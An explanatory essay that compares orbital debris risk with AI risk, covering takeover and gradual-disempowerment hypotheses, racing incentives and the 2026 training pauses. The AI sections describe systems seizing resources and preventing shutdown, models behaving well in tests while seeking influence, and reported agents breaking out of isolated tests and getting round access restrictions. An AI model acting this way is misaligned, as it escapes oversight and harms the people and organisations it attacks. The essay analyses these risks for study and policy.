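The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of satellites, because each satellite can hit any of the others. Among 100 satellites there are 4,950 pairs, and among 200 there are 19,900. If N satellites move at random through a layer of space, the expected number of collisions per second is about

½ × N² × A × v / V,

where A is the area within which two satellites would collide, v is their relative speed and V is the volume of the layer. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, apply this formula to a crowded layer 30 kilometres thick, at an altitude of 550 kilometres. They use a speed of 10 kilometres a second and an area of 300 square metres, which counts any pass within about 10 metres as a collision. The density they use implies about 3,600 satellites in the layer. The table shows what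 would happen with half or twice as many if none of them could steer.

| Satellites in the layer | Pairs | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1.6 million | 43 days |
| 3,600 | 6.5 million | 11 days |
| 7,200 | 25.9 million | 2.7 days |

Doubling the number of satellites doubles each one's risk of collision and also doubles the number at risk, so collisions become four times as frequent.

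The company that launches a satellite bears only part of this risk. If its satellite hits another company's, both lose a satellite, and the fragments endanger others in nearby orbits for years. *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) reports that the average satellite earned a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015. A company that doesn't launch gives up that profit and leaves room for a competitor, so it is in a similar position to Hardin's herdsmen. SpaceX is a partial exception. It bears much of the risk it creates because its Starlink internet satellites make up about two thirds of all active satellites.

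### From Iridium and Cosmos to constant steering

On 10 February 2009, the working American communications satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian satellite, 780 kilometres above Siberia. They collided at about 11.5 kilometres a second and broke into more than 2,000 fragments large enough to track. It was the first collision between two whole satellites. Thiele and colleagues attribute it mainly to poor sharing of information about planned manoeuvres, but the collision also depended on an earlier decision to leave Cosmos 2251 in an orbit where it would stay for many years after it stopped working.

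The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reports that explosions and other breakups still produce more debris than collisions. A single deliberate act can also create a lot of debris. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test, leaving over 3,000 trackable fragments, more than the accidental collision between two satellites in 2009.

According to figures in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026), the number of active satellites in low Earth orbit grew by nearly 12,000 in the five years to July 2026, to roughly 15,000. In 2026, companies asked American regulators for permission to launch over 1.2 million more, many of them as data centres, though most of these may never be launched.

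Operators have avoided another such collision largely by steering. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. Most of these weren't needed to prevent a collision, because operators steer even when the chance of one is very small. Operators also have to ignore some risks. An operator that ignored 100,000 close passes a year, each with a one in a million chance of a collision, would have a 9.5% chance of at least one collision that year.

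### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues' "CRASH Clock" is the expected time until two tracked objects in low Earth orbit would come close enough to collide if all this steering stopped.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The calculation assumes that every satellite can no longer steer or control which way it points, and that satellites move at random within each layer. In practice, operators arrange their satellites to avoid crossing paths at the same moment, and this arrangement would take time to break down. Thiele and colleagues checked the assumption of random movement by simulating the actual orbits. The rate of close passes was within a factor of two of the formula's prediction.

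The result also depends on what counts as a collision. Satellites that pass within 10 metres of each other may not collide, depending on how their long solar panels are turned. With a limit of 4.8 metres, the June 2025 figure rises from 5.5 to 23 days. The Brighter Side of News reports in *Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days* that the team had already revised its first published figure of 2.8 days after other specialists commented. On the other hand, the clock leaves out objects too small to track, which can also destroy a satellite.

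Aaron Rosengren, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who did not take part in the study, said the exact number matters less than the trend (Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions—Now They Have Days*). The expected time fell about thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025 with either limit, which supports his point.

A total loss of control is unlikely, but a solar storm could cause a partial one. Storms heat and expand the upper atmosphere, which increases drag and makes orbits harder to predict. Estimates of a satellite's position can then be wrong by several kilometres, so operators may not know which way to steer. During a storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days. The great storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the storm is the hazard and the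 need for constant steering is the vulnerability, which has grown with each launch.

The clock does not measure how close the world is to a runaway chain of collisions. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which did lasting damage but did not end shipping. Companies could keep using the affected orbits, but at greater risk and cost.

### Have some orbits already passed the threshold?

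Kessler had estimated the critical number of satellites once before, in a 2001 paper with Phillip Anz-Meador. The table compares those results with the ones he and Lewis published in 2025, for altitudes up to about 1,000 kilometres.

| Objects in orbit in | Altitudes at or above the runaway threshold | The same, leaving out rocket stages |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | 800–970 km | None |
| March 2025 | About 520–1,000 km | About 520–1,000 km |

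The 2001 study found that satellites did nearly ten times as much as rocket stages to make orbits unstable, so it also calculated a "best case" without the stages. Leaving them out removed the runaway zone, partly because rocket stages were then larger than satellites on average. By 2025 the average satellite was larger than the average stage, and leaving out the stages made little difference. The estimated thresholds hardly changed between the two studies, and the runaway zone grew because there were many more satellites.

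Lewis now thinks the 2025 result was probably too pessimistic, because it was based on the assumption that no satellite could steer. That assumption matters most between about 520 and 600 kilometres, where many of the objects are working Starlink satellites. It matters less higher up, where there are more dead satellites and old rocket stages that cannot steer.

In his 2026 paper, Lewis examined 16 existing and planned groups of satellites, or constellations, assuming that each was alone in orbit and that steering prevented 99% of collisions. Even so, six might exceed their runaway threshold and three more their unstable one. The result did not depend only on the number of satellites. OneWeb, with 637 satellites at about 1,200 kilometres, exceeded its unstable threshold, while a planned Starlink service with 15,000 satellites in much lower orbits did not. Lewis often had to guess the size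 of the satellites in planned constellations, and some of his results depend on those guesses.

Part of the disagreement is about what "runaway" means. In these models, it means that debris would grow without limit over an infinite time if operators kept replacing their old satellites. An orbit can pass that threshold and still be usable for decades. ESA's simulations show that debris in low Earth orbit would increase even if launches stopped, because the objects already there would keep colliding. If present trends continue, ESA expects that a cascade of collisions could follow over the next few centuries.

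One collision between intact satellites in nearly 70 years is too little evidence to settle the matter. Operators therefore face an uncertain threshold, as did Barrett and Dannenberg's groups when they failed to cooperate. Most of the loss would fall on people who use these orbits later.

### The five-year rule

Under long-standing international guidelines, operators should remove satellites from low Earth orbit within 25 years of the end of their mission. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, set a limit of five years. ESA adopted the same limit for its own projects in 2023.

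Compliance is improving but still poor. Many satellites fly low enough to fall in time without any action. Among the rest, the share that met a five-year limit varied between 5 and 65% over the past decade, according to ESA. ESA says that even the common target of 90% would not reduce the amount of debris, and that the rate has to come close to 100%.

The rule also lets large constellations leave many dead satellites in orbit. Suppose a company keeps 10,000 satellites in service, and each works for five years and then drifts down for another five. The company retires 2,000 a year, so at any time 10,000 dead satellites are drifting down, as many as are working. Lewis wants operators to keep steering their satellites until they re-enter the atmosphere, as some already do. In his model, this consistently allows larger constellations than the five-year rule does.

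He also criticizes regulators for assessing the risk from one satellite at a time. ESA's standard, for example, allows each satellite a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 of hitting something larger than a centimetre between the end of its mission and re-entry. But if 10,000 satellites were all at that limit, about ten would hit something that size.

### Removing old debris

The five-year rule does nothing about objects that have been in orbit for decades. J.-C. Liou and colleagues at NASA estimated in 2010 that removing about five large objects a year could stabilize the amount of debris, provided that operators disposed of 90% of new satellites and rocket stages properly. They assumed the launch rates of that time, so five a year is probably too few now. In 2024 the Japanese company Astroscale flew a spacecraft to within about 15 metres of an old rocket stage to inspect it, but capturing a tumbling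 object of several tonnes is much harder. A dead satellite also still belongs to its owner, so nobody else may legally remove it without permission.

Rao and colleagues argue that removing debris also encourages companies to launch more satellites. If companies will accept a 0.1% yearly risk of losing a satellite, and a clean-up lowers that risk, they will launch more until it is back at 0.1%. In their model, removing half of all debris every year at no cost recovers at most 9.5% of the value that overcrowding destroys, and in some cases slightly increases the loss. This argument is weaker for large derelict objects in high orbits, because removing them also protects people who will want to use those orbits much later.

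### A yearly fee for each satellite

Rao and colleagues propose charging operators a fee for every year that a satellite stays in orbit. The fee would cover the risk the satellite creates for others, much as a carbon tax covers the harm from emissions. In their model, the best fee rises from $14,900 per satellite in 2020 to about $235,000 in 2040, or from 0.7% to 11% of the average profit in 2015. Even a low fee has an effect, because without one companies keep launching until the last satellite barely pays for itself. Unlike a tax on launches, a yearly fee also gives operators a reason to bring down satellites that no longer earn much.

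With the fee, the long-run value of the satellite industry in 2040 would be about $3 trillion instead of $600 billion. Rao and colleagues consider their results accurate only to an order of magnitude. Their model assumes that runaway debris growth cannot happen, so it probably understates the benefit. But it uses no data from the large constellations that now dominate low orbits. It also measures value to the industry, so it may miss losses to customers if fewer satellites made service slower or more expensive.

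No state has adopted such a fee. A country that charged one on its own would put its companies at a disadvantage, while foreign operators would benefit from safer orbits without paying. Governments would also have to decide how to treat military satellites. About a fifth of the satellites in orbit in 2018 had acknowledged military users, and few governments would let an international body decide how many they may keep. International guidelines on debris are not binding, and no organization has the power to collect a fee worldwide.

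Rao and colleagues answer that it would not need one. Each government could collect the fee from its own operators and keep the money, as long as all charged the same rate. Cheating would be harder than with carbon dioxide, because radar can track every satellite. The United States also has unusual influence, since it licenses most active satellites and foreign companies need FCC approval to serve American customers. It could make the fee a condition of that approval, much as the Montreal Protocol attached conditions to trade. This would put little pressure on Chinese constellations that serve other markets, and American companies would cite those constellations as a reason not to pay.

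## Artificial intelligence: sudden takeover or gradual loss of control

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence disagree about what form a disaster would take. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes two hypotheses. In the "decisive" hypothesis, an AI system far more capable than people causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilization. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

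The usual argument for the decisive hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh takes mainly from Bostrom, has two parts. First, an extremely capable system can have any goal, including a harmful one. Second, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so a capable system would have reason to seize resources and prevent people from switching it off. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, uses them to make better plans, and then takes over factories and power stations, becoming harder to stop with each gain. This fits Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

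### From weakened institutions to collapse

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imaginary world in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it almost impossible to discuss politics using shared facts, and people can't be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. Criminals hack household appliances and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. People censor themselves because governments watch them so closely.

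Automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Civilization survives all this, but then collapses in six steps:

1. A cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents at once.
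2. Financial markets, which AI has already made unstable, crash.
3. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small faults in AI systems get worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. So many essential systems have failed together that civilization may never recover.

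The trigger in this scenario is too large to illustrate the hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that AI had already weakened, but a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A local power cut that grew into a worldwide crisis would show more clearly what the earlier damage contributed.

The last step of Kasirzadeh's argument is the weakest. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the world would be unable to recover. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and was above its 2019 level in 2021.

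A chain of six steps is also less likely than it may seem. If the first step had a 70% chance of happening, and each later step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 12% chance. A vivid story is therefore little evidence of a high probability. This doesn't refute the general hypothesis, because Kasirzadeh offers the scenario only as an illustration and other chains could lead to the same result.

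Critics may also say that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to monitor them, as financial regulators monitor banks. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains why accidents may not give enough warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had gradually reduced their cash reserves. As long as banks that ran short could borrow from others, no failure was serious enough to lead to stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Nobody has developed a comparable test for a society that depends on AI, and Kasirzadeh does not say where the dangerous thresholds are.

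She proposes addressing decisive risks through international monitoring of the most advanced systems, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes separate bodies that would each watch one sector, such as finance or energy, and share what they found.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could lead to existential catastrophe without a collapse. A company that employs people for work that AI does better and more cheaply will lose customers to competitors. Its managers have the same reason to hand over their decisions to AI. A government can use AI to deliver services faster, and voters can ask an AI assistant which party would suit them best. Each choice may be sensible, but together they remove people from the economy, politics and culture.

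Institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The table uses invented figures to show how a government could become richer while needing its citizens less.

| | Most work done by people | Most work done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages (billion dollars) | 700 | 100 |
| Taxes on companies and investors (billion dollars) | 300 | 1,900 |
| Total (billion dollars) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
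| Share of revenue directly at risk in a general strike | 70% | 5% |

The second government could afford generous payments to everyone, but citizens would have little to bargain with if it decided to cut the payments. Countries that live on oil revenue are an imperfect precedent. Many have governments that answer to few of their citizens, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive citizens' loss of bargaining power.

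Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-made news and entertainment can make people more willing to accept those laws. Eventually people might be unable to get even the resources they need to live, so humanity could go extinct.

| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
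| Cause | One extremely capable system | Many systems that each do limited damage | Many sensible decisions to let AI replace people |
| Course | A rapid takeover | Growing weakness, then a shock | A steady loss of human influence, perhaps in a growing economy |
| Result | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | Collapse without recovery | Institutions that no longer need to serve people |

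*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the last two as a single pathway, in which AI displaces workers who then cannot afford basic necessities. But the two need different remedies, because redistribution could replace people's wages without restoring their influence. Stress tests could also miss disempowerment, because it can happen without any system failing.

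### Christiano's whimper and bang

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described similar dangers in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can use it to reduce reported crimes, but it is much harder to measure whether people are really safer. As the technology becomes more powerful, the force might do better on its target by suppressing complaints than by preventing crime. Companies might likewise increase their profits by manipulating customers.

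People would notice and correct some of these problems. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need other automated systems to make the corrections, and those would also pursue measurable goals. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper". Many people would be getting richer, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

He also describes a sudden loss of control, which he calls a "bang". Training could produce systems that seek influence, because behaving well in tests can gain them more of it. They would behave usefully while people could still replace them. The gradual loss of control would then make a sudden loss easier to trigger. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could cause some automated systems to fail, and the disruption could make others fail too. This would leave behind powerful systems that people could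 no longer remove, unlike an ordinary industrial accident.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course after delegating their work to AI. He imagined 100 billion AI workers doing almost everything in the world, who could stop anyone who tried to go back to the old arrangement.

The slow phase might not last long. In the comments on his 2019 post, Christiano said that AI might take over by force perhaps about a year after things started to go wrong. He also wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

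### Would anyone notice in time?

Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, doubted in the same discussion that a gradual loss of control could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI systems (ones that do what the people responsible for them want), he argued, they would use them to make better ones and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If people had already lost the power to do so, they would soon lose almost all control.

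Kulveit and colleagues would answer that aligning each system with its owner is not enough. An honest assistant could tell a company director that automation was making citizens powerless, but the director would still lose business by keeping human staff. The warning could still help if governments used it to write rules binding every company. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest where governments can still make and enforce such rules.

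*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that citizens could lose influence when governments no longer need their work. But it sees little reason why the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would also lose power if their systems were aligned. On this view, the likely result is rule by a small group rather than the disempowerment of all humanity. Competition could force even these leaders to accept decisions they didn't understand, but there would be few of them, and they could still negotiate with one another. The objection weakens the claim that everyone would lose control, but people outside the small group could still lose it.

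Voters in a democracy might also elect a government that reversed course, since a large majority can change the law. The owners of AI companies would presumably notice if their own interests were at risk. Christiano expected some states to slow down, but thought they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Falling behind is a serious obstacle for one country acting alone, but a much smaller one for an agreement among the few countries that lead in AI.

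Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group underestimate resistance. Their accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but not the strikes, protests and political movements that could check it. He cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who won limits on AI use after a strike in 2023. He also expects outcomes to vary from place to place. The European Union's social protections, for example, might soften the effect of job losses.

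This criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Not all of Jedlička's examples support his argument. The textile workers lost, and the writers won partly because the studios needed them, which is the kind of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. But Jedlička is right that people may organize while they still have that power. He adds that the conflict could itself be abrupt, and that the mere expectation of an AI system capable of taking over could start it before any such system existed.

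All these accounts are speculative. Christiano himself wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe must be very unlikely. Good evidence shows that competition can push companies and states into choices they would collectively prefer to avoid, but nobody has shown that using AI would make such choices irreversible. The dispute is largely about whether people would recognize the danger while they could still act on it.

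### What tests of single answers miss

Developers usually test AI systems by checking their answers to particular questions. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that such tests can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. Their position paper, published in October 2026, draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

In one hypothetical case, someone keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But the assistant may store the explanations the user has accepted and keep returning to them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

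Suppose that each answer from an AI system makes the user one percentage point more certain that their friends are untrustworthy, and that a safety test rejects only answers with an effect of more than five points. Every answer would pass, but if the effects add up, 40 answers could take the user from 30% to 70% certain. The effects may instead fade or cancel out, and testing answers one at a time can't show which of these happens.

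Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms get too little attention:

- A dangerous answer is a clear event that a tester can copy and show to others. A gradual change in someone's judgement leaves no such record.
- It is hard to identify the cause. A lonely person may use an assistant more because they are lonely, or become lonelier because they use it.
- Researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. An average can also hide opposite effects. One study of social media found that use went with greater well-being in some teenagers and lower well-being in others.

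Conversational AI could affect people more strongly than social media does because it can write a reply for one person instead of choosing among existing posts. It may also remember what that person said about work, health and relationships. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and stress that repeated use can also do good.

The few long-term studies they cite give mixed results. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that three weeks with an overly agreeable assistant changed how people sought advice and made contact with other people less satisfying. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found no significant differences between the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them. Another study, which lasted a week, found that AI companions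 briefly reduced loneliness.

Studies lasting a few weeks provide little evidence about the effects of years of use, and they could easily miss a rare harm. If an assistant with 500 million users seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them, it would harm 500,000 people, but a trial with 1,000 participants would include only about one such case.

Li and colleagues want developers to test whole histories of use, with the same memory settings customers will have, and to report how long the tests lasted. They acknowledge this is expensive. It could also require researchers to store very private conversations, so they recommend keeping as little data as possible and asking for consent. A simple tool would need much less testing than a permanent personal adviser.

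### Why developers keep racing

Companies that build advanced AI have a reason to move faster than they would all prefer. Suppose five companies can each gain $10 billion by racing ahead instead of taking more time over safety. Each one that races adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost every company $500 billion, which adds $5 billion to each company's expected loss. The table shows the expected result for one company, in billions of dollars.

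| Other companies that race | It races | It slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | −10 |
| 4 | −15 | −20 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, and if all five race, each loses 15 billion on average, not counting the harm to everyone else.

This problem is easier to solve than cutting carbon emissions because fewer companies are involved. Five companies can watch one another more closely than a billion drivers can, and a government can regulate them directly. But the law may prevent competitors from agreeing on how fast to release products, and a foreign company might not join such an agreement.

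Even a cautious regulator might allow the AI race to continue. Vredenburgh points out that a rule against taking serious risks gives different answers when applied to one decision and to many. Suppose a regulator forbids any release with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator would allow a release with a 0.1% chance, but 100 independent releases of that kind have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Accumulative harm raises the same problem, because each new use of AI may weaken society too little to matter on its own.

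In February 2026 the developer Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This change fits the table, since a company that expects its rivals to continue would lose business by stopping and might barely reduce the total risk.

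### The pauses of 2026

An open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 asked all developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. Several pauses followed in 2026, after AI systems broke into real computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be in an isolated cybersecurity test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI later suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during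 badly configured tests. It then stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models, as the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

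These pauses do not show that the companies had solved their collective action problem. In the example above, a company that learns its own system adds three percentage points of risk instead of one can expect to gain 10 billion dollars by racing but lose 15 billion, so it should slow down even if nobody else does. An incident can give a company this kind of information and also expose it to lawsuits and lost customers. Competitors did not all stop at the same time. Google, for example, announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though with restricted access at first.

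Some executives asked for coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one measure it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

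On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors could help the companies trust one another, as inspections help countries do in arms control. But the promises don't by themselves limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company that expects to profit from developing it faster than its rivals still has the same reason to do so.

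### Did incidents matter more than gradual harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused specific work within weeks of discovering specific failures, whereas the general warning of 2023 had produced no pause. This timing suggests that the incidents changed what the companies did. Journalists similarly give more coverage to sudden disasters than to slow ones.

European law offers some support for the idea that lawmakers neglect gradual harm. In July 2026 the European Union postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. Unfair hiring decisions can add up to serious harm without any one of them attracting attention. The same reform banned AI-generated intimate images and images of child sexual abuse, which have identifiable victims. But companies had lobbied against the high-risk rules because they were costly to follow, so neglect is not the only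 explanation for the delay.

Gradual harms have sometimes led to regulation too, without a dramatic accident first. Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling some of their AI characters in response. Such services raise the concerns about long-term use that Li and colleagues describe.

Other differences could explain the companies' response. A developer can stop a training run and repair the fault that let an agent escape, but no single repair would restore the jobs or independent judgement that people lose when AI replaces them. The systems had also become much more capable since 2023. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules, which would have been a reason for caution even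 without the break-ins. There were only a few pauses, all in one industry and one year, so nobody can separate these causes.

The incidents had much less effect on binding law in the United States. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, but the government chose a voluntary accord, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

Waiting for accidents is a dangerous way to make policy. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh replies that the accident would have to be severe enough to persuade governments but not so severe that humanity could not recover. A regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a means to an end. Christiano says that if developers become good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized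 failures to warn people before a large one.
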